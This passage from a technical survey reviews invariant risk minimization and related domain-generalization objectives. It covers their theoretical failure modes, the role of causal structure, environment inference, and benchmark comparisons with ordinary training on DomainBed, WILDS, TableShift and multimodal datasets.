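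Much of the conflict disappears if the reading is always right. IRM, class-conditional matching and V-REx then all accept it in both cases. Feature matching still rejects it, because the distribution of an accurate feature must vary with the share of cows.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this last point into a theorem. Let d_Y be the distance between the mixes of labels in two environments and d_Z the distance between the feature distributions, both on a scale from 0 to 1 (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, any classifier built on those features satisfies

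error in A + error in B ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

Better matching lowers d_Z and so raises the minimum total error. If cows make up 50% of A and 90% of B, and the features are perfectly matched, the bound is about 7%. The counting argument from the IRM paper gives a higher minimum here, 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, but it also applies when matching is imperfect.

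Feature matching can also fail when class shares are equal. In another example from the same paper, the inputs in A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The inputs in B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both perfectly. Moving A's inputs up by 1 and B's down by 1 makes the two distributions match exactly, but points that coincide have opposite labels, so every classifier's error rates in A and B add up to 100%.

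Zhao and colleagues then trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new dataset rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy on the original dataset kept rising. This was domain adaptation, where the new environment has no labels, so the fall in accuracy can't be seen during training. In domain generalization, all the training environments have labels, so the same conflict is visible during training, as lowering the penalty raises the training loss.

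Class-conditional matching avoids this particular problem, but *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that it is incompatible with ordinary feature matching when class shares differ between environments. In a two-class example, if cows have the same feature distribution in both environments and so do camels, a different mix of the two gives a different overall distribution, unless the features do not distinguish cows from camels at all.

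Changes in class proportions also cause problems for IRMv1 in practice. Krueger and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits differed between environments. At one severe level of imbalance, they tried 340 random settings for each method. IRMv1 never did better than chance, and V-REx beat chance in only 4.4% of the trials.

### Causal structure as the deciding factor

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that these notions of invariance contradict one another because each suits a different kind of problem. They start with a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops varied. These factors affect the photograph but do not cause the disease, though they can correlate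 with it, for example if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight.

An ideal representation would stay the same if someone changed only the spurious factors. Wang and Veitch assume that all causal relationships are the same in every environment, and that only the correlation between the label and the spurious factors varies, because of a hidden common cause. They prove that only three causal structures fit these assumptions and that an ideal representation meets a different condition in each.

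| Causal structure | Example | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the stable features | eye disease and retina photographs | the distribution of features within each class |
| The stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause acts on those features | medical tests that include causes and effects of a disease | the distribution of the label given the features |
| The stable features cause the label, and the hidden cause acts on the label directly | reviews that readers rate as helpful, where cheerful writers attract cheerful readers | the overall distribution of features |

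IRM relaxes the condition in the second row. Wang and Veitch prove that, for problems of the first kind, IRM needs a correction that weights the examples so that every environment has the same class proportions. People who use IRM often do this without reporting it, and Wang and Veitch point out that the weighting changes the causal assumption.

They tested this on a miniature of Colored MNIST with two binary features. "Shape" agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. "Colour" agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments and 10% in the test environment. The proportion of each class varies widely across the training environments. When the label caused the shape, plain IRMv1 learned a predictor that changed its answer with the colour. Its test accuracy, calculated from its published outputs, would be 42.5%, while the reweighted version relied on shape and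 reached the best possible 75%. When the shape caused the label, plain IRMv1 reached 75%, and the reweighted version output zero for every input.

When the classes are equally common, the two causal structures produce the same data, so the original Colored MNIST cannot be used to distinguish them. This limits the practical value of the advice, because someone has to know the causal structure, which can be debatable even for photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues treat labels from human annotators as a response to the picture, while Wang and Veitch treat a photograph as an effect of the condition it shows.

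Earlier results give the theory some support. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call ordinary feature matching "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ. Wang and Veitch note that class-conditional versions consistently did better in that paper's experiments. They attribute this to the label causing the input in those tasks, though they offered this explanation after the results were known.

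The theorem also runs in only one direction. A representation that ignores the spurious factors meets the matching condition, but a representation that meets the condition may still use them. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example with two inputs,

x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a,

where only c determines the label and a is a constant that depends on the environment. They choose the training environments so that the changes in c within each class exactly offset the changes in a. The feature x₁ then has the same distribution within each class in both environments, and it classifies every training example correctly. In a new environment its accuracy is 62.5%. The correct feature, x₁ − x₂, is always right but fails the matching condition.

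Mahajan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the stable feature did have the same distribution within each class, alongside a simpler spurious feature. ERM scored 57.6% in the new environment, and three class-conditional methods scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when training gave similar representations to examples known to share the same stable feature, but this information is unavailable for most datasets.

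### Inferring environments

All of these methods need to know which environment each example came from, and many datasets do not record it. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL that infers the environments:

1. Train a reference network with ERM.
2. Keep this network fixed and divide the training examples into two groups, choosing the division that makes the network's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
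3. Train a new network with an invariance method such as IRM, using the two groups as environments.

On Colored MNIST, the reference network relies mostly on colour. The split that best exposes this puts the examples whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in one group and is always wrong in the other, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, so IRM can use shape as the stable feature. Creager and colleagues found that IRM worked slightly better with these groups than with the original environments, which differ much less from each other.

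The method depends on the reference network having learned the wrong feature. If the network had relied on shape, step 2 would have divided the examples by whether shape agreed with the label. Colour would then have agreed with the label 85% of the time in both groups, and IRM would have kept colour and discarded shape.

*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2022) proves that no method can avoid such a dependence in general. Without environment labels, further assumptions or additional information, the data do not determine which features are invariant. Suppose, for example, that colour in Colored MNIST agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of the same size, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. In a second scenario, shape agrees 70% and 80% of the time, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both. The invariant feature is shape in the first scenario and colour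 in the second. But if the errors in colour and shape are independent within each environment, the pooled data have the same distribution in both scenarios. An algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them, however much data it has.

Lin and colleagues therefore use additional information about each example, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, also called ZIN, uses this information to learn a division of the examples into environments that exposes unstable features, and trains the predictor to be invariant across them. They prove that this identifies the invariant features under two main conditions. The relationship between each spurious feature and the label must vary with the additional information, and that information must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. A date could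 fail the second condition if doctors revised the definition of a diagnosis during data collection, because identical patients could then receive different labels on different dates.

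## Comparisons with ordinary training on shared benchmarks

Papers that propose an invariance objective usually report that it beats ERM. But they use different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results are hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested such methods under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were also two of the IRM paper's four authors, so a bias against IRM is unlikely.

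### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets. For each algorithm, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each on 80% of the data.
3. Use the remaining 20% to select one of the 20 networks, and measure its accuracy in the test environment.
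4. Do this for every choice of test environment, and repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

The first version, from July 2020, compared nine algorithms using 45,900 trained networks. The nine included ERM, IRM, and four methods that match feature distributions: CORAL, MMD, and domain-adversarial training with and without class conditioning. Another was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to environments with larger errors. On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, every algorithm started from the same 50-layer network, ResNet-50, and used the same data augmentation.

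The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environments, from that first version. The networks were selected using held-out data from the training environments.

| Dataset | Environments | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three levels of agreement between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | six angles of rotation | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
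| PACS | photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | four camera-trap locations | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | six styles of image | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

IRM averaged one point below ERM, almost entirely because of DomainNet. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 71.3% and IRM 71.1%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point.

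Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) added five algorithms, including V-REx, for the version published at ICLR, and trained 58,000 networks. With the same selection method, ERM now averaged 66.6%, IRM 65.4%, V-REx 65.6% and CORAL 67.5%. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

The published version also made a weaker claim about earlier research. In 2020, the paper's ERM had beaten the best published result on each of the four datasets listed. By 2021, a newer method had reached 87.8% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for the paper's ERM, so the published version claimed only that ERM was ahead on average, by 81.9% to 81.6%. The paper attributes part of ERM's strength to using a 50-layer network instead of an 18-layer one, which raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm gained over ERM.

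Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the algorithms have settings that make them behave like ERM, such as a penalty weight of zero. A method can therefore match ERM because the selection step chose a network trained with hardly any penalty, so a tie does not show that the penalty is harmless.

They also caution that a broad negative claim is impossible to prove, because it always depends on the experimental setting, and that better implementations of some methods might still beat ERM. They question whether these are the right datasets, and whether a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons at all.

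### Choosing settings without the test environment

DomainBed compares three ways of selecting a network. The first uses held-out data from the training environments, which makes sense if the test environment resembles them. The second, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, holds out each training environment in turn for validation, then trains a final network on all of them with the settings that scored best on average. This assumes that the training and test environments come from a common distribution of environments. The third uses held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of how much results could improve with better selection.

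The table gives average accuracy in percent, again from the first version.

| Data used for selection | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Left-out training environment | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM scores slightly below ERM when networks are selected on held-out data from the training environments, but almost 12 points above it when they are selected using test data. As in the original experiment, a network can reach about 85% accuracy in the training environments by using colour, but at most 75% by using shape. The first method therefore selects a network that uses colour, even if one of the 20 IRM networks has learned to ignore it. A network that uses colour scores only about 10% in the original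 test environment, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

The scores near 52% are higher than 10% because DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn. When it tests on one of the two original training environments, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled data, so ERM gains little from using it. Suppose a network scores 10% in the reversed environment and 75%, the most that shape allows, in each of the other two. Its average is (10 + 75 + 75)/3 = 53.3%. All nine algorithms scored close to this figure, between 51.5% and 52.0%. A network that always relied on shape would average up to 75%.

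Cross-validation does even worse here because there are only two training environments. Leaving one out leaves a single environment for training, with no second environment to compare it with, as an invariance penalty requires. If one of the two is the reversed environment, a network that learns to use colour in one scores far below chance in the other, while a network that learns nothing scores 50%. The procedure therefore favours settings that prevent learning. Scores of 10%, 50% and 50% average 36.7%, which is ERM's score under cross-validation in the published version.

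This problem explains much less of the results on the other datasets. With selection on the test environment, IRM's overall average is 0.3 points above ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the remaining six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM about 69.0%. In the published version, with this kind of selection, IRM scored 67.7% on Colored MNIST, V-REx 67.0% and ERM 57.8%, yet IRM and V-REx both had lower overall averages than ERM. A better selection rule could make IRM outperform ERM on Colored MNIST, but these results don't suggest that it would on photographs.

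The test isn't conclusive, however. To limit the use of test data, DomainBed considers only the final state of 20 networks per algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the scores may be too high, because the search uses test data, or too low, because it is so small.

The choice of criterion can also change the ranking of the algorithms. In the published paper's results, CORAL averages 65.0% under cross-validation and ERM 63.2%. This 1.8-point gap contradicts the paper's statement that no algorithm's average beats ERM's by more than one point under any criterion.

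Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every new algorithm come with its own model selection rule, and that researchers label results that relied on test data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warns that information from the test environment can still leak into the results under DomainBed's standard procedure, and recommends evaluating algorithms on more than one test environment.

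### WILDS

The WILDS benchmark uses shifts that arise in practice, such as those between hospitals, cameras or users. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets, and higher is better in each row.

| Dataset | Environments | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | hospitals | accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
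| iWildCam (animals) | cameras | macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | users | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | demographic groups | worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

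Koh and colleagues ran all four methods on eight datasets that involve new environments. IRM scored below ERM on all eight, and CORAL scored below ERM on seven. Some of these differences are within the noise. On the hospital data, the standard deviation between runs of the same method was 6 to 8 points, so the difference between 70.3% and 68.4% means little. Other differences are much too large to be noise. IRM scored less than half as high as ERM on the camera data, and on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches it scored 8.2%, compared with 29.9% for ERM.

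CivilComments is the exception, but it does not test new environments. The task is to recognize toxic comments equally well whichever demographic group they mention, and all of the groups appear in the training data. Group DRO does best because it gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. CORAL and IRM also beat ERM, but their penalties may have contributed nothing. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to their code, which used extra examples from the smaller group when training with these two methods.

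WILDS also selects models differently, using validation environments that are in neither the training data nor the test data, such as a third set of cameras. Koh and colleagues found that selecting on these environments gave test results as good as or better than selecting on the training environments. They suggest that selecting on separate environments works better in WILDS than in DomainBed because many WILDS datasets have far more environments, which also differ less from one another. The camera dataset, for example, covers 323 cameras, while PACS has four styles. Because WILDS already selects models on new environments, the problem seen on Colored MNIST is less likely to explain its weak results.

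Koh and colleagues were still optimistic that later algorithms would make better use of the large number of environments and the additional information about them. They pointed out that CORAL was designed for domain adaptation and group DRO for known subgroups, so neither was meant for new environments.

### Averages and the worst environments

A method that gives up some average accuracy for stability might still do better in the most difficult environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that evaluations based on averages may have hidden such gains. Their method, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to a network's losses in the training environments, then minimizes the loss at a chosen percentile α. With α = 0.9, it aims to keep the loss below a low value in about 90% of environments. As α approaches 1, EQRM increasingly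 pushes the losses to be equal across environments, much like V-REx.

They trained networks on 243 cameras from iWildCam and measured the loss separately for each of 48 new ones. Lower is better.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.95 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.50 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 |

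IRM beats ERM at the 90th percentile, which a comparison of means would miss, but it is worse at the median and much worse at the 99th percentile. IRM therefore does not simply trade average performance for better results on the worst cameras. EQRM is better than ERM in every column. But with only 48 cameras, the 99th percentile depends on one or two of them, and Eastwood and colleagues warn that the test cameras may not be representative.

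In the second dataset, models make predictions about molecules, and each molecular structure is a separate environment. EQRM and ERM had similar mean losses (0.053 and 0.051), but EQRM's loss in the worst environment was 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM. Since environments contain fewer than four molecules on average, the worst one may reflect just a few unusual compounds. IRM can't be compared using the published results, because its lowest loss in any environment is listed as 0.098, above its mean of 0.073, and its percentiles are identical to those from the camera data.

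On the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST, EQRM averaged 64.1%, ERM 63.3%, IRM 61.6% and CORAL 64.6%. These datasets have at most six environments each, too few to compare percentiles.

### Tabular data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, extended the comparison to tabular data. They collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, education and finance. When a well-tuned standard model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, its accuracy falls by about 34 percentage points at schools absent from the training data. When the task is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days, accuracy falls by about 6 points for patients admitted from a source absent from the training data. Ten of the tasks have several training environments, which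 invariance methods need.

The study compared 19 methods, including IRM, V-REx, CORAL, MMD and domain-adversarial training. No method consistently beat the baselines, which were a plain neural network and three widely used methods based on decision trees. Some robustness methods narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they also lowered in-distribution accuracy, and a gap that narrows for that reason is of little use.

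These results come from data with named variables, the kind for which statisticians developed invariant causal prediction. The difficulty of extracting meaningful features from pixels therefore can't explain weak results here.

Gardner and colleagues also found that in-distribution accuracy and the change in label frequencies together account for 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. The training objective could still make a useful difference within a single task, because the figure covers 15 very different tasks and much of the variance is probably between them.

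*Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for predicting numbers instead of categories, shows a similar pattern. In one set of its results, ERM has an error of 875 and IRM 871 on one measure, and 1.353 and 1.348 on another. ERM has the lower error where the two differ most in that set, at 1,576 compared with 1,782 for IRM, but repeated runs of each method vary by more than 100.

### Later results on the DomainBed datasets

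Some newer methods report larger gains on the DomainBed datasets than the original study did. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) proposes a contrastive method, which trains a network by comparing examples with one another and aims to connect the representations of different environments. It reports 47.5% on DomainNet, compared with 44.0% for ERM, 80.0% on VLCS, compared with 77.3%, and 53.7% on Terra Incognita, compared with 47.8%. It beats the best competing method by less than one percentage point on each dataset. DomainBed's finding that nothing beats ERM by much therefore applies only to the algorithms it tested.

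Published gains can shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists both published and reproduced scores. On Terra Incognita, the published score for IB-ERM, a variant of ERM, is 56.4%, about ten points above the standard DomainBed score for ERM of 46.1%. In the reproduction, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, a gap of 1.3 points.

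Some papers still compare new methods with scores copied from older studies, which is risky because baseline scores vary between studies. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes its baseline scores on PACS from the published DomainBed study, including 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives 83.8% for ERM on the same dataset, almost two points lower. It also gives 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr, so Fishr's lead over ERM is about as large as the difference between the two ERM scores.

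PACS may also no longer be hard enough to separate good methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM averages 98.6% on PACS with a simple classifier on top of a large CLIP model.

A method could help with one type of distribution shift and still show no gain when results are averaged over several datasets. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier comparison by Ye and colleagues that separates two types. In a correlation shift, as in Colored MNIST, the link between a spurious feature and the label changes. In a diversity shift, the test environment contains features that never appeared in training, as when a network trained on cartoons has to classify sketches. Ye and colleagues found that algorithms that do well on one type tend to do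 poorly on the other.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) compares training objectives on data from phone sensors. In one of its two test settings, no objective differed significantly overall from ordinary training (ERM). In the other, none was significantly better and several were significantly worse. The best alternative, ERM++, had a non-significant average gain of 0.8 points. Most of the drops in performance occurred with one network architecture, so how much an objective hurts performance also depends on the network.

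Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, introduced MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets and 95 combinations of training and test environments. All methods used the same data splits and similar hyperparameter searches, with selection on the training environments. Most of the nine methods are designed for multimodal data, and the comparison does not include IRM. The method closest to the older invariance objectives is JAT, which uses adversarial training to make the features invariant across environments.

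The table shows average accuracy (%) in new environments after training on several others. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on data from the test environment itself.

| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
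| Faults in motors, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialized methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently best. MBCD, for example, ranks first on kitchen actions but last on motor faults, where it scores below ERM. Still, "marginally" understates some of these results. The best method gains about 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults, and JAT beats ERM on all four tasks.

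It's less clear that invariance is responsible for JAT's gains. Dong and colleagues also trained each method on a single kitchen and tested it on the others. JAT scored 53.5% and ERM 51.3%, a lead of 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 points with two training kitchens. A method can't learn invariance across environments from only one, so much of JAT's advantage on this task probably comes from some other part of its training.

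A large pretrained CLIP model reached 91.1% on the action dataset of humans, animals and cartoon figures without any training on the benchmark, far above every specialized method. But on the kitchen action dataset, the best pretrained model that Dong and colleagues tried reached only 39.7%, about 20 points below ERM.

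## The view that the objectives do not capture invariance

One explanation for this record is that the formulas do not capture invariance. Relying only on relationships that hold everywhere may be a sound aim, but a network can meet IRM's condition, or come extremely close, and still use features that change between environments. If this is why the methods fail, a better formula could succeed. Most of the evidence comes from models simple enough that researchers can work out exactly which predictor each objective selects.

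### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of classification. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

invariant features = y · μ + noise of variance σ²

environmental features = y · μₑ + noise of variance σₑ²

The values μ and σ² are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² vary. For cows and camels, μ would describe how strongly the animal's shape indicates a cow, and μₑ how strongly the surroundings do. The network receives only a mixture of these features, but the mixture contains enough information to recover each one. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not from a shortage of examples.

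Their first result covers linear mixtures and linear representations, with dₑ environmental features and E training environments. If E is greater than dₑ, then, barring coincidences, every useful representation that meets IRM's condition ignores the environmental features. If E is at most dₑ, and no environment's μₑ is a weighted sum of the others, some representation meets the condition, uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM selects the most accurate predictor that meets its condition, so in this second case it selects one that uses environmental features.

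An invented example with two environmental features, grass and fences, shows how this happens. All noise has variance 1, and shape averages y everywhere. Grass averages 2y in environment A and y in environment B, while fences average y in A and 2y in B. Their sum averages 3y in both environments, so the best classifier using shape and this sum is the same in A and B. It fails in environment C, where grass averages −2y and fences average −y.

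| Features used | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy in C |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 84% | 84% |
| grass + fences | 98% | 2% |
| shape, and grass + fences | 99% | 7% |

The sum also satisfies class-conditional matching, because its distribution within each class is the same in A and B, and V-REx, because a classifier that uses it has the same error in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several similar objectives. They also prove that a predictor based only on environmental features, like the one in the second row, can beat the best invariant predictor in training if those features are informative enough.

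In a third training environment where grass and fences both average 2y, their sum would average 4y, which would show that the sum is not invariant. No other combination of the two is equally strong in all three environments. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the environmental features must satisfy, and with more than dₑ equations, the only solution is to set all these weights to zero.

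The theorem in the original IRM paper also requires many environments. With 10 invariant features, 100 environmental features, and a representation that keeps 10 dimensions, it requires at least 112 environments, while the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 101. The original theorem did not establish whether fewer would be enough, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that 100 are not.

Colored MNIST passes this test because it has two training environments and one environmental feature, colour. The photographic datasets in DomainBed fall far short. Most of them leave three environments for training, which by this count can rule out at most two environmental features, and DomainNet leaves five, which can rule out at most four. Camera-trap locations alone differ in vegetation, light, distance to the animals and much else.

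A shortage of environments can explain why IRM does no better than ERM, but not why it sometimes does far worse. On the WILDS camera dataset, which has 243 training cameras, IRM scored less than half as high as ERM. Even 243 environments may be too few for a network that computes thousands of features, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such a large gap.

The required number of environments also depends on the objective, and a better method can succeed with the same data. Suppose the environmental noise in the model above has variance 1 in A and 2 in B. Within each class, the covariance matrix of the inputs then differs between A and B only because of the environmental features. If a weighted sum of the inputs has the same within-class variance in both environments, it must contain only invariant features. Two environments are therefore enough, however many environmental features there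 are. This method, called subspace recovery, finds those sums first and then trains an ordinary classifier on them. It makes strong assumptions, namely that the mixture is linear, that the spread of the invariant features is constant, and that the spread of every environmental feature and every combination of them changes. Still, it supports the claim that IRM's formula leaves some information about what is invariant unused.

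### Predictors that only look invariant

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even a large number of environments may not help. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features when the environmental features have values typical of the training environments, and otherwise uses all the features with the same weights as ERM. The predictor is identical to the ideal one on nearly all training examples, because nearly all of them have these typical values. On the few others, it uses more information than the ideal predictor, which lowers its training error.

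This barely raises the penalty, because the share of training examples in the second region shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. One version of the theorem bounds that share by exp(−dₑ/8), which for 100 environmental features is at most about four examples in a million. Suppose there are three training environments and a new one whose features centre on a point about 4.4 times as far from each class's centre in the training data as a typical training example is. The predictor then gives the same answers as ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the new environmental features also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time.

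This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it, since the network would have to learn a switch that affects almost none of its training examples. The construction works not only against IRM but against any method that judges a predictor only by its behaviour on the training data, unless the method restricts the predictor in some other way. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

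Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, ERM would do just as well and invariance methods would be unnecessary. Colored MNIST is an intermediate case. Its test images are red and green digits like those in training, only in different proportions, so there is no unfamiliar region where a predictor could switch to a second mode. But neither training environment reverses the link between colour and label, and ERM fails where IRM can succeed.

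The number of environments needed depends on how they vary. Kamath and colleagues consider environments set by one or more adjustable numbers, such as the share of images where colour agrees with the label. They assume that inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that all probabilities are analytic functions of these numbers, which means roughly that their behaviour over any small range determines it everywhere. Then, for almost any two environments, a predictor that meets IRM's full condition in both meets it in all of them. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. In their counterexample, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time throughout the training range, but that rate starts to change just outside it. The training data cannot be used to tell whether the probabilities are analytic or only continuous.

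### A non-invariant rule that IRMv1 accepts

All of this applies to the principle of IRM, but the practical version, IRMv1, has a weaker condition because it considers only rescaling the network's outputs. Kamath and colleagues show what this weaker condition permits by reducing Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape x₁ and colour x₂. The inputs and the label y are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

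With the original proportions, IRMv1 selects a rule that uses only shape, as intended. Kamath and colleagues then changed the proportions so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

Consider rules of the form f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. IRMv1's slope is zero when the average of f² equals the average of f·y. The average of x₁y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average of x₂y, written b, is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.8b. The condition is therefore

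w₁² + w₂² + 1.6b · w₁w₂ = 0.8w₁ + b · w₂.

For this to hold at both values of b, the terms that contain b must balance, so 1.6w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the invariant rule 0.8x₁ or the rule that always outputs 0. The other is w₁ = 0.625, and the remaining terms then give w₂ = ±0.33. The rule 0.625x₁ + 0.33x₂ uses colour but still has a penalty of zero. Because b has dropped out, the penalty is zero in every environment of this kind, however many are added.

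The table compares average losses.

| Rule | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.69x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant: 0.8x₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty weight: 0.625x₁ + 0.33x₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the rule that uses colour because that rule has a lower training loss than the invariant rule. The selected rule relies on colour more than ERM's rule does and has a higher loss than ERM's when the colours reverse. Increasing the penalty weight worsens the problem by increasing the reliance on colour.

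The rule passes because two errors cancel. When shape and colour agree, which is the more common case, it outputs 0.96 in their direction, slightly more than the average label of 0.95 or 0.93, depending on the environment. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29 in the direction of shape, less than the average label of 0.38 or 0.50. No single multiplier can correct both errors. Full IRM allows a classifier that adjusts each output separately, but the best adjustments differ between the two environments, so full IRM rejects this rule and selects 0.8x₁.

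Bottou supplied the algebra that shows when such rules exist. With this loss, they appear once shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, so the problem could not appear in the standard demonstration. Extra training environments do not change which rule is selected as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them.

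In this example, however, the failure does not lower accuracy. ERM, IRMv1 and the invariant rule all predict the label that shape indicates, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment and differ only in confidence. Since most benchmarks report accuracy, this failure cannot by itself explain their results.

When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM over 100 random settings. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a design closer to the two-input model.

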